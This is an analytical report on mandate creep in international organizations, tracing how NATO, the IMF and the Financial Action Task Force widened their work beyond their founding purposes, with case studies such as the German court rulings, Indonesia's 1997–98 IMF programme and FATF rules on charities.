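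On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaida's attacks on the United States, members invoked Article 5, the only time they have done so. NATO's war in Afghanistan had a different legal basis. In August 2003 NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force, which the Security Council had authorized to help keep order in and around Kabul. That October the Council authorized the force to operate throughout the country. NATO moved into the north and west first, then in July and October 2006 into the south and east, where the fighting was hardest. At its peak the force had more than 130,000 troops, who were fighting an insurgency, training an army and helping to rebuild a state.

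NATO leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept in Lisbon in November 2010. It listed three "core tasks": collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security, which covers partnerships, arms control and the admission of new members. Work that NATO had taken up as an exception in the 1990s was now a core task alongside the collective defence promised in Article 5.

Four months later, at the end of March 2011, NATO took command of the air campaign in Libya, where the Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government. The campaign ended seven months later, shortly after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had used a mandate for protecting civilians to overthrow a government. About half of NATO's 28 members took part, and Germany was among those that did not.

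### The German rulings

In Germany these changes reached the courts. Article 59 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, requires parliament to approve any treaty that regulates Germany's political relations. The government therefore needed a vote in the Bundestag, the lower house, before agreeing to a Strategic Concept that amended the NATO treaty, but it could agree alone to one that only developed what the treaty already contained. The judges had to decide when an organization has gone beyond the treaty its members ratified.

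Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first faced the issue of NATO's new tasks when German crews were flying in NATO radar planes over Bosnia and German soldiers had joined the UN operation in Somalia. Two parties went to court, including the liberal FDP, which was itself in the government. The court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) allowed such operations. The Basic Law lets Germany join a "system of mutual collective security", and the judges held that a defensive alliance can be one if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace. They also held that the government must get the Bundestag's approval for every armed deployment, normally in advance. The eight judges split four to four on whether NATO's new tasks had in effect changed the North Atlantic Treaty, so that complaint failed.

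The PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, then challenged the 1999 Concept. It argued that the treaty limited NATO to self-defence and provided only for consultation about other threats, so the Concept in effect amended the treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the claim in November of that year.

The judges first asked whether governments had meant to bind themselves to something new. The Concept had no ratification clause, most of it described the political situation in general terms, and it obliged no member to join a crisis operation. The judges agreed with the PDS that crisis response was "an important expansion of NATO's tasks" that the treaty had not implied, and that leaders had dropped the 1991 assurance about unchanged rights and obligations. But they would infer an amendment only from a clear contradiction with the treaty, and they found none, because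 the treaty's wording leaves room for development and the promise of collective defence was intact.

They then held that a development short of amendment does not need parliament's consent, since otherwise the government could not conduct foreign policy effectively. They admitted that informal steps could gradually change what a treaty means. They thought the Bundestag could protect itself by questioning ministers, controlling the budget, and voting on new members and on each deployment of troops.

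Finally, the judges held that parliament had approved a particular programme when it consented to the treaty in the 1950s, and that the government would exceed its powers if it helped to develop NATO in a way that broke the treaty's "essential structural decisions". Breaking a single provision would not be enough. NATO had to keep its basic mission of preserving peace in the European and North American area. Even a vote of the Bundestag could not authorize Germany to take part in an alliance that no longer served peace or that prepared wars of aggression.

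The PDS had borrowed the legal scholar Georg Ress's phrase "treaty on wheels" for an agreement that carries an organization beyond what parliament approved. Paulus (2002), in *Quo vadis Democratic Control*, accepted that the Concept was not an amendment but thought the judges had given the government far too much freedom. He pointed out that governments can come under strong political pressure to join operations that are formally voluntary. The Bundestag's own vote could also be a weak check. Six days before the ruling, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had combined the vote on sending troops to the American-led war on terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government, and many members who opposed the deployment voted for it anyway.

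In 2007, the PDS's parliamentary successor invoked the regional limit to challenge the use of German reconnaissance jets in Afghanistan. It argued that the NATO mission there served Afghan security and had lost its link to the Euro-Atlantic area. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* kept the requirement of a regional link but found that the mission met it, because a stable Afghanistan would protect NATO members from future attacks. On that reasoning, an operation anywhere can meet the requirement if governments can plausibly connect it to their own security.

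The judges also declined to review the decisions that mattered most, NATO's takeover of the Afghan mission in 2003 and the mission's expansion in 2004, because the six-month deadline for such complaints had passed. The government had argued that a claim of "creeping" development could not be used to get around the deadline. Such a deadline makes mandate creep hard to challenge, because by the time the small steps add up to something objectionable, most are too old to contest.

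### Survival or choice

NATO may have taken on new work to survive, or its members may have decided to use an alliance they already had. Godwin took the first view, writing that NATO had lost its "single overarching mission" and had since "sought a new mission to justify its existence". The timing fits, since NATO took up peace operations just as its original work was running out. The American senator Richard Lugar popularized the idea in 1993 with the slogan that NATO would go "out of area or out of business".

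*International Cooperation* (Batkova 2019), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares NATO with two other bodies that reached their original goals. The European Coal and Steel Community closed in 2002, when its fifty-year treaty expired, and the European Community took over its remaining work. The Visegrad Four, a group of central European states founded in 1991, had achieved its main aims, including membership of NATO and the EU, by 2004, but it found new purposes and carried on. It has no permanent secretariat, so officials protecting their jobs cannot explain its survival. Neither NATO nor the Visegrad Four had an expiry date, so both would continue unless their members decided to close them. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a sunset clause may affect whether an institution closes more than the size of its staff does.

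There is stronger evidence that member governments chose what NATO did next. They approved each Concept unanimously, and the troops belong to them. Moens, who studied the negotiation of the 1991 Concept, describes France, and increasingly Germany, as wanting a separate European defence identity but needing NATO's strength in the meantime. No other organization could match NATO's headquarters, common procedures and forces used to working together. In the 1999 Concept, leaders planned to run crisis operations through the same structures as collective defence, which was much cheaper than building new ones.

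NATO also stayed out when its members disagreed. In February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, France, Germany and Belgium temporarily blocked NATO planning even for the defence of Turkey, and the alliance took no part in the invasion. In Libya, members that disliked the war did not contribute aircraft. An ambitious staff could have proposed these operations but could not have carried them out against the members' wishes.

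Still, the wish for NATO to survive did play a part, and Lugar's slogan shows that a politician from its strongest member held it. He was arguing that the alliance was worth keeping and needed a purpose if voters were to keep paying for it. The survival account is right about that motive, but wrong if it attributes it mainly to NATO's bureaucracy.

### Back to defending territory

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO returned its focus to defending its members' territory. At the Wales summit that September, leaders agreed to create a force that could deploy within days and set a goal of spending 2% of national income on defence. From 2017 NATO stationed multinational battlegroups in Poland and the three Baltic states. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, leaders doubled the number of battlegroups to eight and adopted a new Strategic Concept in Madrid that called Russia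 the most significant and direct threat to their security. Finland and Sweden joined, and in 2025 members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035.

NATO returned only partly to collective defence. Its leaders put deterrence and defence first in the 2022 Strategic Concept, but kept crisis management and cooperative security as core tasks. Even as NATO's forces concentrated on collective defence again, leaders also widened what might trigger it by reading "armed attack" more broadly. In 2014 they declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and in 2021 they extended this to attacks in space.

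NATO ended most of its large operations abroad, though for different reasons.

| Operation | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peace force in Bosnia | 1995–2004 | The European Union took over |
| Air war over Kosovo | 1999 | Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw |
| Peace force in Kosovo | From 1999 | Shrank from about 50,000 troops to about 5,000 |
| Afghanistan | 2003–2021 | NATO left when the United States withdrew |
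| Air war over Libya | 2011 | Gaddafi's government fell |
| Patrols against Somali pirates | 2008–2016 | Attacks had fallen sharply |

Most of these operations ended because they had completed their tasks, another organization had taken over or the largest contributor had left, and none ended because governments concluded that crisis management was outside NATO's mandate.

The Trump administration has come closest to making that argument. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, it said it wanted to end the perception of NATO as a "perpetually expanding alliance". In February 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, called for a "NATO 3.0" that would look more like the Cold War alliance than the one that followed, with Europeans providing most of their continent's conventional defence. According to press reports that month citing NATO diplomats, the United States was pressing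 NATO to close a training mission it had run in Iraq since 2018 and to shrink its Kosovo force.

NATO leaders did not announce that the alliance would drop any task when they met in Ankara in July 2026. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) reaffirms Article 5, names Russia and terrorism as threats, and reports that European members and Canada increased core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025. It does not mention crisis management, Kosovo or the mission in Iraq. The leaders also pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine, which is not a member, and called on Iran to respect freedom of navigation in the Strait of Hormuz, far outside the area Article 6 covers. Mark Rutte, the secretary general, adopted Colby's label but used it for the shift of responsibility towards Europe and Canada. NATO's *Secretary General on the Ankara Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We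 are rebalancing our security for the better".

The United States has not consistently wanted a narrower alliance either. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis from an Estonian research centre, describes an alliance filling gaps left by a declining American role. It also notes that Trump complained loudly before the summit that allies had not supported the war with Iran. His administration wanted NATO to do less abroad, yet it also wanted members' help in a war that Article 5 does not cover. The 2022 Concept still lists crisis management as a core task, so members could agree on another operation like Libya without amending it.

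## The IMF, from balance of payments to structural conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency and advises all 191 of its members on their economies, so it has much less in common with a safety regulator than an arms inspectorate has. We study it here because its growth is the best documented of any international organization's. Scholars have read its loan agreements and counted the conditions in them, and since 2001 the Fund has had an Independent Evaluation Office that publicly criticizes it.

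### Lending with conditions

Forty-four governments designed the Fund at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. In the 1930s countries had devalued their currencies and blocked imports to protect their reserves, making their neighbours poorer. Under the new system every member fixed the value of its currency and changed it only to correct a serious imbalance.

A country has a balance-of-payments problem when it owes more abroad than it can earn or borrow. The Fund would lend it foreign currency from a common pool, giving it time to recover without hurting other countries. Each member pays into the pool according to its quota, which is based roughly on the size of its economy and largely determines its votes.

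The founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, allows lending only "under adequate safeguards". In the 1950s the Fund made this phrase the basis for conditional lending, or conditionality. It pays out a loan in instalments, and a borrower that misses the agreed conditions may not get the next one. The Fund adopted its first guidelines on the practice in 1968 and replaced them in 1979 and 2002, according to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a staff presentation.

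The system of fixed exchange rates broke down between 1971 and 1973, and the Fund lost one of its two main jobs, supervising that system. In 1978 its members amended the Articles to let each country choose its own exchange-rate arrangement and told the Fund to watch over those choices. Their parliaments or governments ratified the change, so it isn't mandate creep. The legal mandate in the Articles has stayed the same since, and the growth that followed took place under it.

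### Targets and structural conditions

A macroeconomic target is a number for the whole economy, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit or a floor under the central bank's reserves. The government decides how to reach it. To cut the deficit by 2% of national income, it can raise taxes on the rich, shrink the army or cancel a dam. A structural condition removes that choice by prescribing a change to a law, a firm or an institution, such as passing a bankruptcy law, selling the telephone company or reorganizing the customs service.

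Under the 1979 guidelines, conditions that could hold up an instalment were normally to cover only macroeconomic variables. Conditions of this kind on other variables were allowed only in exceptional cases, when the programme could not work without them because of their macroeconomic effect. Developing countries had pressed for limits like these. The guidelines stayed in force for 23 years.

Structural conditions multiplied anyway. The Fund later counted an average of two or three a year per programme in the mid-1980s and a dozen or more in the late 1990s. Counts that include every kind of structural condition give about 17 a year for the decade from 1995. The exception had become standard practice, although nobody had amended the Articles or the guidelines.

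Part of the explanation is spillover. After the debt crisis of 1982, many borrowers in Latin America and Africa met their deficit targets, sank into recession and asked the Fund for more money. Staff concluded that the causes were loss-making state firms, controlled prices and weak tax offices, which deficit targets didn't address. From 1989 the former communist countries asked for help, and some of them had no commercial banks or bankruptcy law. Powerful members also pushed for structural conditions. In 1985 the US treasury secretary, James Baker, proposed new lending to debtor countries in return for market reforms, and in 1986 and 1987 the Fund opened two "structural adjustment" lending facilities for poor countries.

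### Indonesia, 1997 and 1998

Indonesia became the most notorious case. Its government had run sound budgets for years, but its companies had borrowed heavily in dollars. When investors fled South-East Asia in the summer of 1997, the rupiah fell and the companies could not repay. In November the Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion as part of a larger international package. President Suharto, who had ruled for three decades, signed a second and much longer agreement in January 1998, and a third followed in April.

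The agreements mixed formal conditions with looser promises. These were among the main ones.

| Condition or promise | Agreed | Link to the currency crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run a budget surplus of about 1% of national income | October 1997 | Standard remedy, though overspending had not caused the crisis |
| Keep credit tight | October 1997 | Direct, since high interest rates reward investors who hold rupiah |
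| Close 16 failing banks | October 1997 | Direct, since lenders distrusted the banks |
| End the state food agency's monopolies on importing wheat, soybeans and garlic | October 1997 | Weak |
| Give the central bank independence | January 1998 | Indirect, since it was printing money to prop up banks |
| Abolish the clove monopoly run by Suharto's son | January 1998 | Weak, except as a sign of good faith |
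| End tax breaks for the same son's "national car" | January 1998 | Weak, except as a sign of good faith |
| Stop public funding for the national aircraft maker | January 1998 | A small saving |
| Break up the plywood cartel | January 1998 | Weak |
| Phase out fuel subsidies | April 1998 | Direct, since the weak rupiah had made them very costly |

Only the first two are macroeconomic targets, and the first proved wrong for the circumstances. The Fund relaxed it as the economy collapsed, and by June accepted a deficit of 8.5% of national income. There was a strong case that one structural condition, closing banks, was necessary, but the government guaranteed only small deposits, and savers who feared their own bank would be next started a run. In January the government had to guarantee all deposits.

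The other conditions are harder to justify. Morris Goldstein, an economist who had been deputy director of the Fund's research department, later counted about 140 structural commitments in the Indonesian programme at its peak. Yet the October agreement had no plan for the main problem, the companies' dollar debts, and Indonesia did not agree a framework for them with foreign creditors until the following June. In May the government had raised fuel prices by as much as 71% in a single step, though the Fund had agreed to a gradual phase-out of subsidies. Riots followed, and Suharto resigned on 21 May. The economy shrank by about 13% that year.

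Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had been Ronald Reagan's chief economic adviser, attacked the Asian programmes in *Foreign Affairs* in early 1998. In "Refocusing the IMF" he proposed that the Fund insist on a reform only if the answer to each of three questions was yes. Does the country need it to regain access to international capital markets? Is it a technical matter that doesn't interfere unnecessarily with the proper business of a sovereign government? Would the Fund demand the same of a major European country that had the same policy? He argued that a country's desperate need for money gave the Fund no moral right to overrule the results of that country's politics.

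Feldstein's test is useful to anyone writing a narrow charter because it separates necessity, jurisdiction and equal treatment, and a body can satisfy one while failing the others. The IMF's demand to end the clove monopoly fails at least the first two, while the bank closures it required pass all three, or nearly.

Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command, replied in the same journal that summer. He argued that weak banks, poor supervision and hidden ties among governments, banks and companies had caused the Asian crisis by destroying investors' confidence, and that lending without dealing with these structural problems would have wasted the money. He thought Feldstein had left out the most important question, whether a programme addressed the causes of the crisis.

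Fischer's point is strong for banks. For cloves and plywood, it also depends on the claim that investors would not return while the president's family controlled so much of the economy, which was at least plausible. The rupiah plunged in January after a budget that seemed to ignore Suharto's promises, and some of Indonesia's own economic officials wanted the Fund's help against monopolies they had failed to remove themselves. But the rupiah kept falling after Suharto signed an agreement to end them. Fischer's question also has no obvious limit, since a country's whole political system can be among the causes of its crisis. The World Health Organization's earlier argument about nuclear weapons had the same problem.

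The Fund's own evaluators came closer to Feldstein's view. In a 2003 report on the crises in Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil, they recommended that the Fund not use a crisis to force through long-delayed reforms that are not critical to resolving it, however desirable those reforms may be.

### Four attempts to cut back

In 2000 the Fund's managing director, Horst Köhler, told staff to use fewer structural conditions. In September 2002 the Executive Board, which represents member governments, adopted new guidelines. A condition now had to be critical to the programme's goals or to monitoring it, or necessary to carry out a specific provision of the Articles or a policy under them. The guidelines also named the Fund's core areas, broadly government budgets, money, exchange rates and the financial system. Staff could still propose conditions outside these areas but had to justify them in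 more detail.

In 2007 the evaluators assessed the result using programmes approved between 1995 and 2004. Programmes still averaged about 17 structural conditions a year. The mix had shifted towards the core areas, but around a third of conditions lay outside them. Governments met only about half of the conditions on time, and many conditions required only a plan, a draft law or a one-off step with little lasting effect. The evaluators proposed a cap of roughly four or five a year, but the Fund did not adopt it. The requirement that conditions be "critical" had failed to restrain the staff partly because the staff who wanted a condition also judged whether it was critical.

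The third attempt reversed the deepening, at least on paper, by changing what happened when a government missed a structural condition. Until 2009 some of these conditions were performance criteria, and a government that missed one needed a formal waiver from the Board before it could draw the next instalment. In March 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Fund abolished structural performance criteria. It kept softer structural benchmarks, which staff weigh together when they review the whole programme.

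The number of structural conditions also fell. *The lender that governs*, an opinion column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing the Fund's 2011 review, gives a figure of about 10 per programme a year between 2008 and 2010, down from 17 or more before. The Fund calls its conditions "more streamlined and focused" on *Conditionality*, a web page that presents its reviews of the crisis programmes.

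To check the Fund's claims of change, the sociologist Alexander Kentikelenis and his co-authors Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King extracted 55,465 conditions for 131 countries from its loan documents from 1985 to 2014. In *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space* (2016), they reported little evidence of a fundamental change and accused the Fund of "an escalating commitment to hypocrisy". Programmes after 2008 brought back many reforms that the Fund said it no longer demanded, and the number of structural conditions rose by 61% between 2008 and 2014.

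Both counts can be right, because the Fund compared 2008 to 2010 with an earlier peak, while Kentikelenis and his colleagues measured upwards from the low point of 2008. Together they show a real fall that did not last. Both also count a demand to publish an audit the same as a demand to privatize a railway, so neither measures how much control governments gave up over policy.

The fourth attempt is still under way. After another review in 2018 and 2019, the IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) tells staff to improve the focus and tailoring of structural conditions, much as staff were told in 2000. The Bretton Woods Project, a London-based group that campaigns on the IMF and World Bank, considers that the 2018 review admitted major flaws without changing practice (*The IMF's 2025 conditionality review*, 2025). The Board concluded the next review on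 14 September 2026, according to McIntire (2026), whose newsletter essay *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* argues that the review confronted real questions without properly answering them.

Powerful members also affect how strict the Fund is with particular borrowers. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a Boston University policy brief, reports that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with looser conditions. Staff ambition would not explain this leniency toward American allies.

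### Surveillance and the word "macrocritical"

Conditions bind only governments that borrow. The Fund reaches other members through surveillance, its regular examination of their economies. Under Article IV, staff visit each country, normally every year, and write a report that the Board discusses. A government can ignore the advice in the report, though investors may read it.

IMF surveillance originally covered exchange rates. In 2007 the Board put financial-sector policy on a par with exchange-rate, monetary and budget policy, and these four became the traditional core. The Fund treats everything else, from labour law to corruption, as a structural issue and tests whether it is "macrocritical", meaning that it significantly influences a country's present or prospective balance of payments or domestic stability.

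Macrocriticality began as a lending term for reforms critical to a programme's macroeconomic goals. It now governs surveillance, while loan conditions follow a separate 2002 standard. Like "threat to the peace", it is a trigger term, and the organization itself decides when it applies. The word "prospective" lets it cover things that have not happened yet.

In a 2014 review, staff warned that a single filter of this kind "could imply a massive expansion" of the Fund's structural advice, some of it beyond its expertise. The Fund therefore added filters, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Enhancing Clarity of Principles for Engagement* describes. Staff take up an issue if it is macrocritical, and they give policy advice on it if the Fund has the expertise. How deeply they go into it depends on how relevant, severe and urgent it is. The Fund has never specified a filter for how often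 they should return to it.

These filters let a lot through. The climate strategy, as quoted by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, called managing the shift away from fossil fuels "a macrocritical policy challenge for almost every IMF member". The strategies for governance and climate implied that staff should advise even where the Fund lacked expertise, which removes the second filter. The Fund adopted a strategy on digital money before it considered the subject macrocritical, because it expected the subject to become so. Staff had usually looked one to five years ahead, but under new guidance in 2022, issues of "economic sustainability" might need a longer view, and almost anything can affect an economy's stability over a long enough period.

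In the evaluators' survey, 31% of staff did not agree that their colleagues shared an understanding of how to apply the term, and staff who had worked at the Fund longer were less likely to agree. Many staff found the term too vague, but many also wanted to keep their discretion.

### The 2024 evaluation

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) examines how the Fund's work widened from 2012 to 2023. Although the legal mandate had not changed since 1978, the Board approved strategies for five new areas between 2018 and 2022: governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. The evaluators called the filters for taking on new subjects "a relatively low hurdle." By then staff were also working on artificial intelligence and industrial policy.

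They also found that the Fund had never declared any newer area to be no longer macrocritical, so a test that can add subjects to the Fund's work has never been used to remove one. The Board found it very hard to agree on what to stop, because its members have different priorities and each activity matters to somebody. Budget plans since 2012 had mentioned ending old work, but cutting it back substantially had "proved elusive", according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office.

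New subjects usually came from senior management. The managing director put all five strategies into a twice-yearly policy agenda before the ministers who guide the Fund mentioned them in their communiqués. Producing an agenda that often gave management a reason to keep finding new subjects, since otherwise it would repeat itself. Work in a few areas began with staff, and small groups of them did the first work on corruption. The Board held 20 informal and eight formal meetings on the five strategies, but most of its directors thought that the managing director and a few member countries with large voting shares had largely decided how far the Fund would go.

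A desire for a larger budget explains little of this expansion. After adjusting for inflation, the Fund spent $1,389 million in the 2003 financial year and $1,376 million in 2023, and its staff grew by only 8.6%. It covered the new work through savings, reallocations and overtime, and some staff complained that the Fund was spread "too wide and too thin". The flat budget did not stop the Fund from taking on new work, but it made the Fund less thorough, including in its core work.

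The Board also could not see exactly what it was paying for, because the Fund's time records did not systematically track which policy areas staff worked on. Even the governments in charge were therefore unsure of the Fund's operational scope, and outsiders have to infer it from evidence such as job postings.

Still, the evaluators concluded that the widening was lawful under the Articles, whose flexible wording the Board had used repeatedly. Members broadly agreed that both the old and the new subjects met real needs, though they disagreed about which new ones mattered most and how far the Fund should go. *The Chair's Summing Up* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2024) records that the Board welcomed this finding in June 2024. The Fund is therefore an awkward example for anyone who sees mandate creep as a bureaucracy escaping its members' control, because its members mostly approved, although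 a government has little reason to refuse advice that it can ignore and that costs it nothing extra.

The IMF's work sometimes lagged behind its declared scope. A 2021 review made gender, climate and inequality part of surveillance, but a later evaluation of the Fund's budget advice found that staff had not applied this change consistently, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*.

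The Fund's expansion went furthest on climate, where it moved from advice into lending. In 2022 it opened the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends at low cost for long-term problems such as climate change. A country generally needs an ordinary IMF programme alongside the loan, which keeps some link to the balance of payments. But the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) reports that some of the reforms attached to these loans fell far outside the Fund's traditional expertise. The evaluation still judged the climate work valuable, especially to poor countries, and found no significant crowding out of other work.

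### The American demand to narrow the Fund

On 23 April 2025 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Fund of mission creep in a speech in Washington, saying it spent disproportionate time and resources on climate change, gender and social issues. The United States wanted to keep the Fund but refocus it on economic stability, with more attention to trade imbalances and to countries such as China that, in the US view, distort trade.

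The United States is the Fund's largest shareholder, with about 16.5% of the votes. It can block the biggest decisions, such as changes to quotas, which need 85%. But most ordinary matters need only a majority of votes, so it could not order the Fund to drop climate change by itself. In the 2026 climate evaluation, most national authorities said the Fund should at least maintain its recent level of climate work. Members with about a third of quotas wanted less and favoured a narrower reading of the mandate. The United States has about 17% of quotas, so the other members who shared its view had roughly the same share between them.

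The Fund nonetheless began to pull back from climate work before any vote to remove a subject. The evaluators describe how some members withdrew support, management signalled less interest in climate and began a streamlining exercise, and staff grew unsure whether the work had a future. They warned that the Fund might cut so far that it could no longer provide services its members wanted. In May 2026 most of the Board's directors agreed that the climate work had been of high value, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026).

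In April 2026 US Treasury Secretary Bessent again called for the Fund to end its work on climate, international development and "social issues" (Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis*, 2026). The Board finished its review of conditionality on 14 September and its review of surveillance three days later. By October Bessent was saying that the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics", citing policy reviews that had restored attention to external imbalances, poor countries' debts and financial risks (Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

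Bessent also said that the refocus "must go further", and some of what he wanted would give the Fund more to do. He asked it to analyse how exchange rates and "non-market policies" drive global imbalances, and warned that it risked "being sidelined" if it kept quiet. Exchange rates are the oldest part of its mandate, but non-market policies include state subsidies and industrial policy, and the evaluators had listed industrial policy among the Fund's newer subjects two years earlier. Part of the American programme therefore replaces one set of structural issues with another.

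Washington also had financial leverage. Members agreed in December 2023 to raise quotas by half, but Congress had still not approved the American share by October 2026, and Bessent said the administration was seeking approval. He named the Resilience and Sustainability Trust's financing as an example of the lower-value work that should make way for new priorities. Staff projections in the climate evaluation suggest that the loan money members have already pledged to the trust could meet demand until November 2030.

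## The Financial Action Task Force, a temporary body made permanent

The IMF's members have found it very hard to drop old work, and the Fund's treaty doesn't require them to decide whether to continue it. A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a set date unless governments renew it, which is supposed to force that decision. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the main international standards against money laundering, worked under a time limit for thirty years. Its members renewed it every time, usually with more to do, and in 2019 they removed the end date.

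### A task force against drug money

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris and declared that the drug problem had reached "devastating proportions", according to the text held by the G7 Information Centre. They created the Financial Action Task Force to study how traffickers laundered their profits through banks and what governments could do about it. It was to report by April 1990.

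The task force had sixteen members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states. Oxford Public International Law's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), a legal commentary, notes that the task force was founded by a very short paragraph in a summit declaration. Parliaments had no treaty to ratify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris provided the secretariat, which began with three full-time staff.

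The idea came largely from the United States, which in 1986 became the first country to make money laundering a crime and won support for a special task force on drugs at the G7's 1988 summit (Börekci Şahan, 2025, *Evolving Phenomenon*).

In 1990 the task force issued its Forty Recommendations, which covered criminal law, the duties of banks and cooperation between governments. The recommendations were not binding, and even the current mandate, FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), creates no legal rights or obligations.

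### How voluntary standards gained force

In 1991 France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first "mutual evaluations", in which experts from other member governments examine a country's laws and report on the gaps. By 1993 nearly all members had made it a crime to launder drug money. Since 2013 evaluators have also rated whether the laws work, judging them against eleven goals, one of which is that the authorities make good use of financial intelligence.

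In 2000 the FATF began to put pressure on governments that had not agreed to peer review. It drew up 25 criteria, reviewed a number of jurisdictions against them and published the names of fifteen with serious weaknesses, none of which was then a member. It also told banks to pay special attention to business with those fifteen.

FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, describes the later version of this process. A country that falls short on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations, or does badly enough on effectiveness, goes to a review group, which agrees a plan and a timetable with its government. If the weaknesses are serious, the FATF names the country in public statements it issues three times a year. Foreign banks then make more checks on the country's customers, charge more or stop doing business there. For the worst cases, the FATF asks every country to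 take countermeasures.

By February 2019 the FATF had reviewed 81 countries and listed 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. Israel and Russia were on the first list and later became members, though the FATF suspended Russia in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. These figures show that listing changes laws, but they are weaker evidence that it stops money laundering, since in 2019 the FATF had yet to find a country highly effective at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts.

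Other bodies gave the standards more force. In 2004 the IMF made assessing compliance with them part of its own work. The Security Council urged all states to apply them in 2005, and in March 2019 it made one of them binding, the requirement that states criminalise financing terrorists even without a link to a particular attack. By then 205 jurisdictions had committed themselves to the standards, mostly through nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF, which had 38 members. The FATF had begun with sixteen members and had become something close to a world regulator without acquiring any legal power of its own.

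### New subjects

| Date | Addition | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Proceeds of serious crimes other than drug trafficking | In some countries these were the main source of laundered money |
| October 2001 | Terrorist financing | The September 11 attacks |
| 2008 and 2012 | Financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, known as proliferation financing | Nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea, and Security Council sanctions against them |
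| 2012 | Tax crimes, and stronger rules on corruption | Pressure from the G7 on tax since 1998, and a G20 request on corruption in 2009 |
| 2018 | Virtual assets such as bitcoin | Growing use by criminals and terrorists |

The first expansion, from drug money to the proceeds of other crimes, was spillover. A bank clerk looking at a suspicious deposit can't tell whether it came from cocaine or extortion, so a rule that covered only drug money was hard to apply. The extension to virtual assets resembles what Adam Siegel called task accretion, since the purpose stayed the same and only the means of moving money had changed.

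Taking on terrorist financing changed the FATF's purpose. Money laundering disguises the proceeds of a crime, but terrorist financing may involve spending legitimate money, such as a salary or a donation, on a crime. The sums can also be small enough to be hard to spot among ordinary transactions. The FATF estimates that planning the September 11 attacks cost about $500,000.

The FATF expanded its work to terrorist financing in less than a month. On 6 October 2001 the G7 finance ministers asked it for standards on the subject, and at an extraordinary meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October it adopted eight special recommendations. These set out detailed steps that governments could take to meet the duties the Security Council had just imposed in resolution 1373, and that evaluators could inspect.

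The FATF took on proliferation financing more gradually. From 2007 it published guidance, separate from its recommendations, to help states carry out Security Council sanctions. In February 2008 the G7 finance ministers, worried about Iran, asked it to cover the problem in a renewed mandate, which it did that April. It added the subject to its recommendations in 2012. So the FATF was doing the work before its members wrote it into the mandate, and before it had a standard to enforce.

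The G7 or the G20 asked for most of these additions, and the secretariat, which had grown to only about 50 people by 2019, was too small to have forced them on anyone. Börekci Şahan, a former head of Turkey's delegation, accuses the United States and the G7 of unduly controlling discussions at the expense of other members. That is one participant's view, but it fits the sequence of requests and responses.

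This may not be mandate creep in the strict sense, because the FATF has no treaty to amend and its ministers openly approved new mandates that included most of the new work. But ministers are a weak check on a body made up of their own officials. According to the Oxford commentary, they had never rejected a document the FATF adopted, as of 2015. Parliaments had no vote on the mandate, although they had to pass the laws that the standards called for.

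### Charities

One of the FATF's special recommendations of October 2001 described non-profit organizations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. It told countries to review their laws so that terrorists could not pose as charities or use charities to move money. This gave governments that already disliked their critics in civil society an international reason to regulate them, and any government that did nothing risked a bad evaluation.

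In 2019 FATF evaluators criticized Turkey's controls on terrorist and proliferation financing. In December 2020 the Turkish parliament passed a law whose title referred to preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior ministry audit associations more intrusively and suspend their officials who were facing terrorism charges. Prosecutors had often brought such charges against activists and journalists. Within months, Amnesty International reported a chilling effect on Turkish groups. In October 2021 the FATF put Turkey on its list of countries under increased monitoring and urged it to make sure that its supervision of non-profits did not disrupt legitimate work. Turkey left the list in June 2024.

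The Turkish government was already hostile to nonprofits before the FATF evaluation, and had closed well over a thousand associations and foundations by emergency decree after the attempted coup of 2016. The evaluation gave it a justification that foreign governments found harder to criticize, since they had endorsed the same standards.

Banks caused a different kind of harm when many of them decided that charities working in conflict zones weren't worth the risk and closed their accounts. The FATF acknowledged in its 2019 history that indiscriminate refusals of this kind had left some non-profits without access to financial services.

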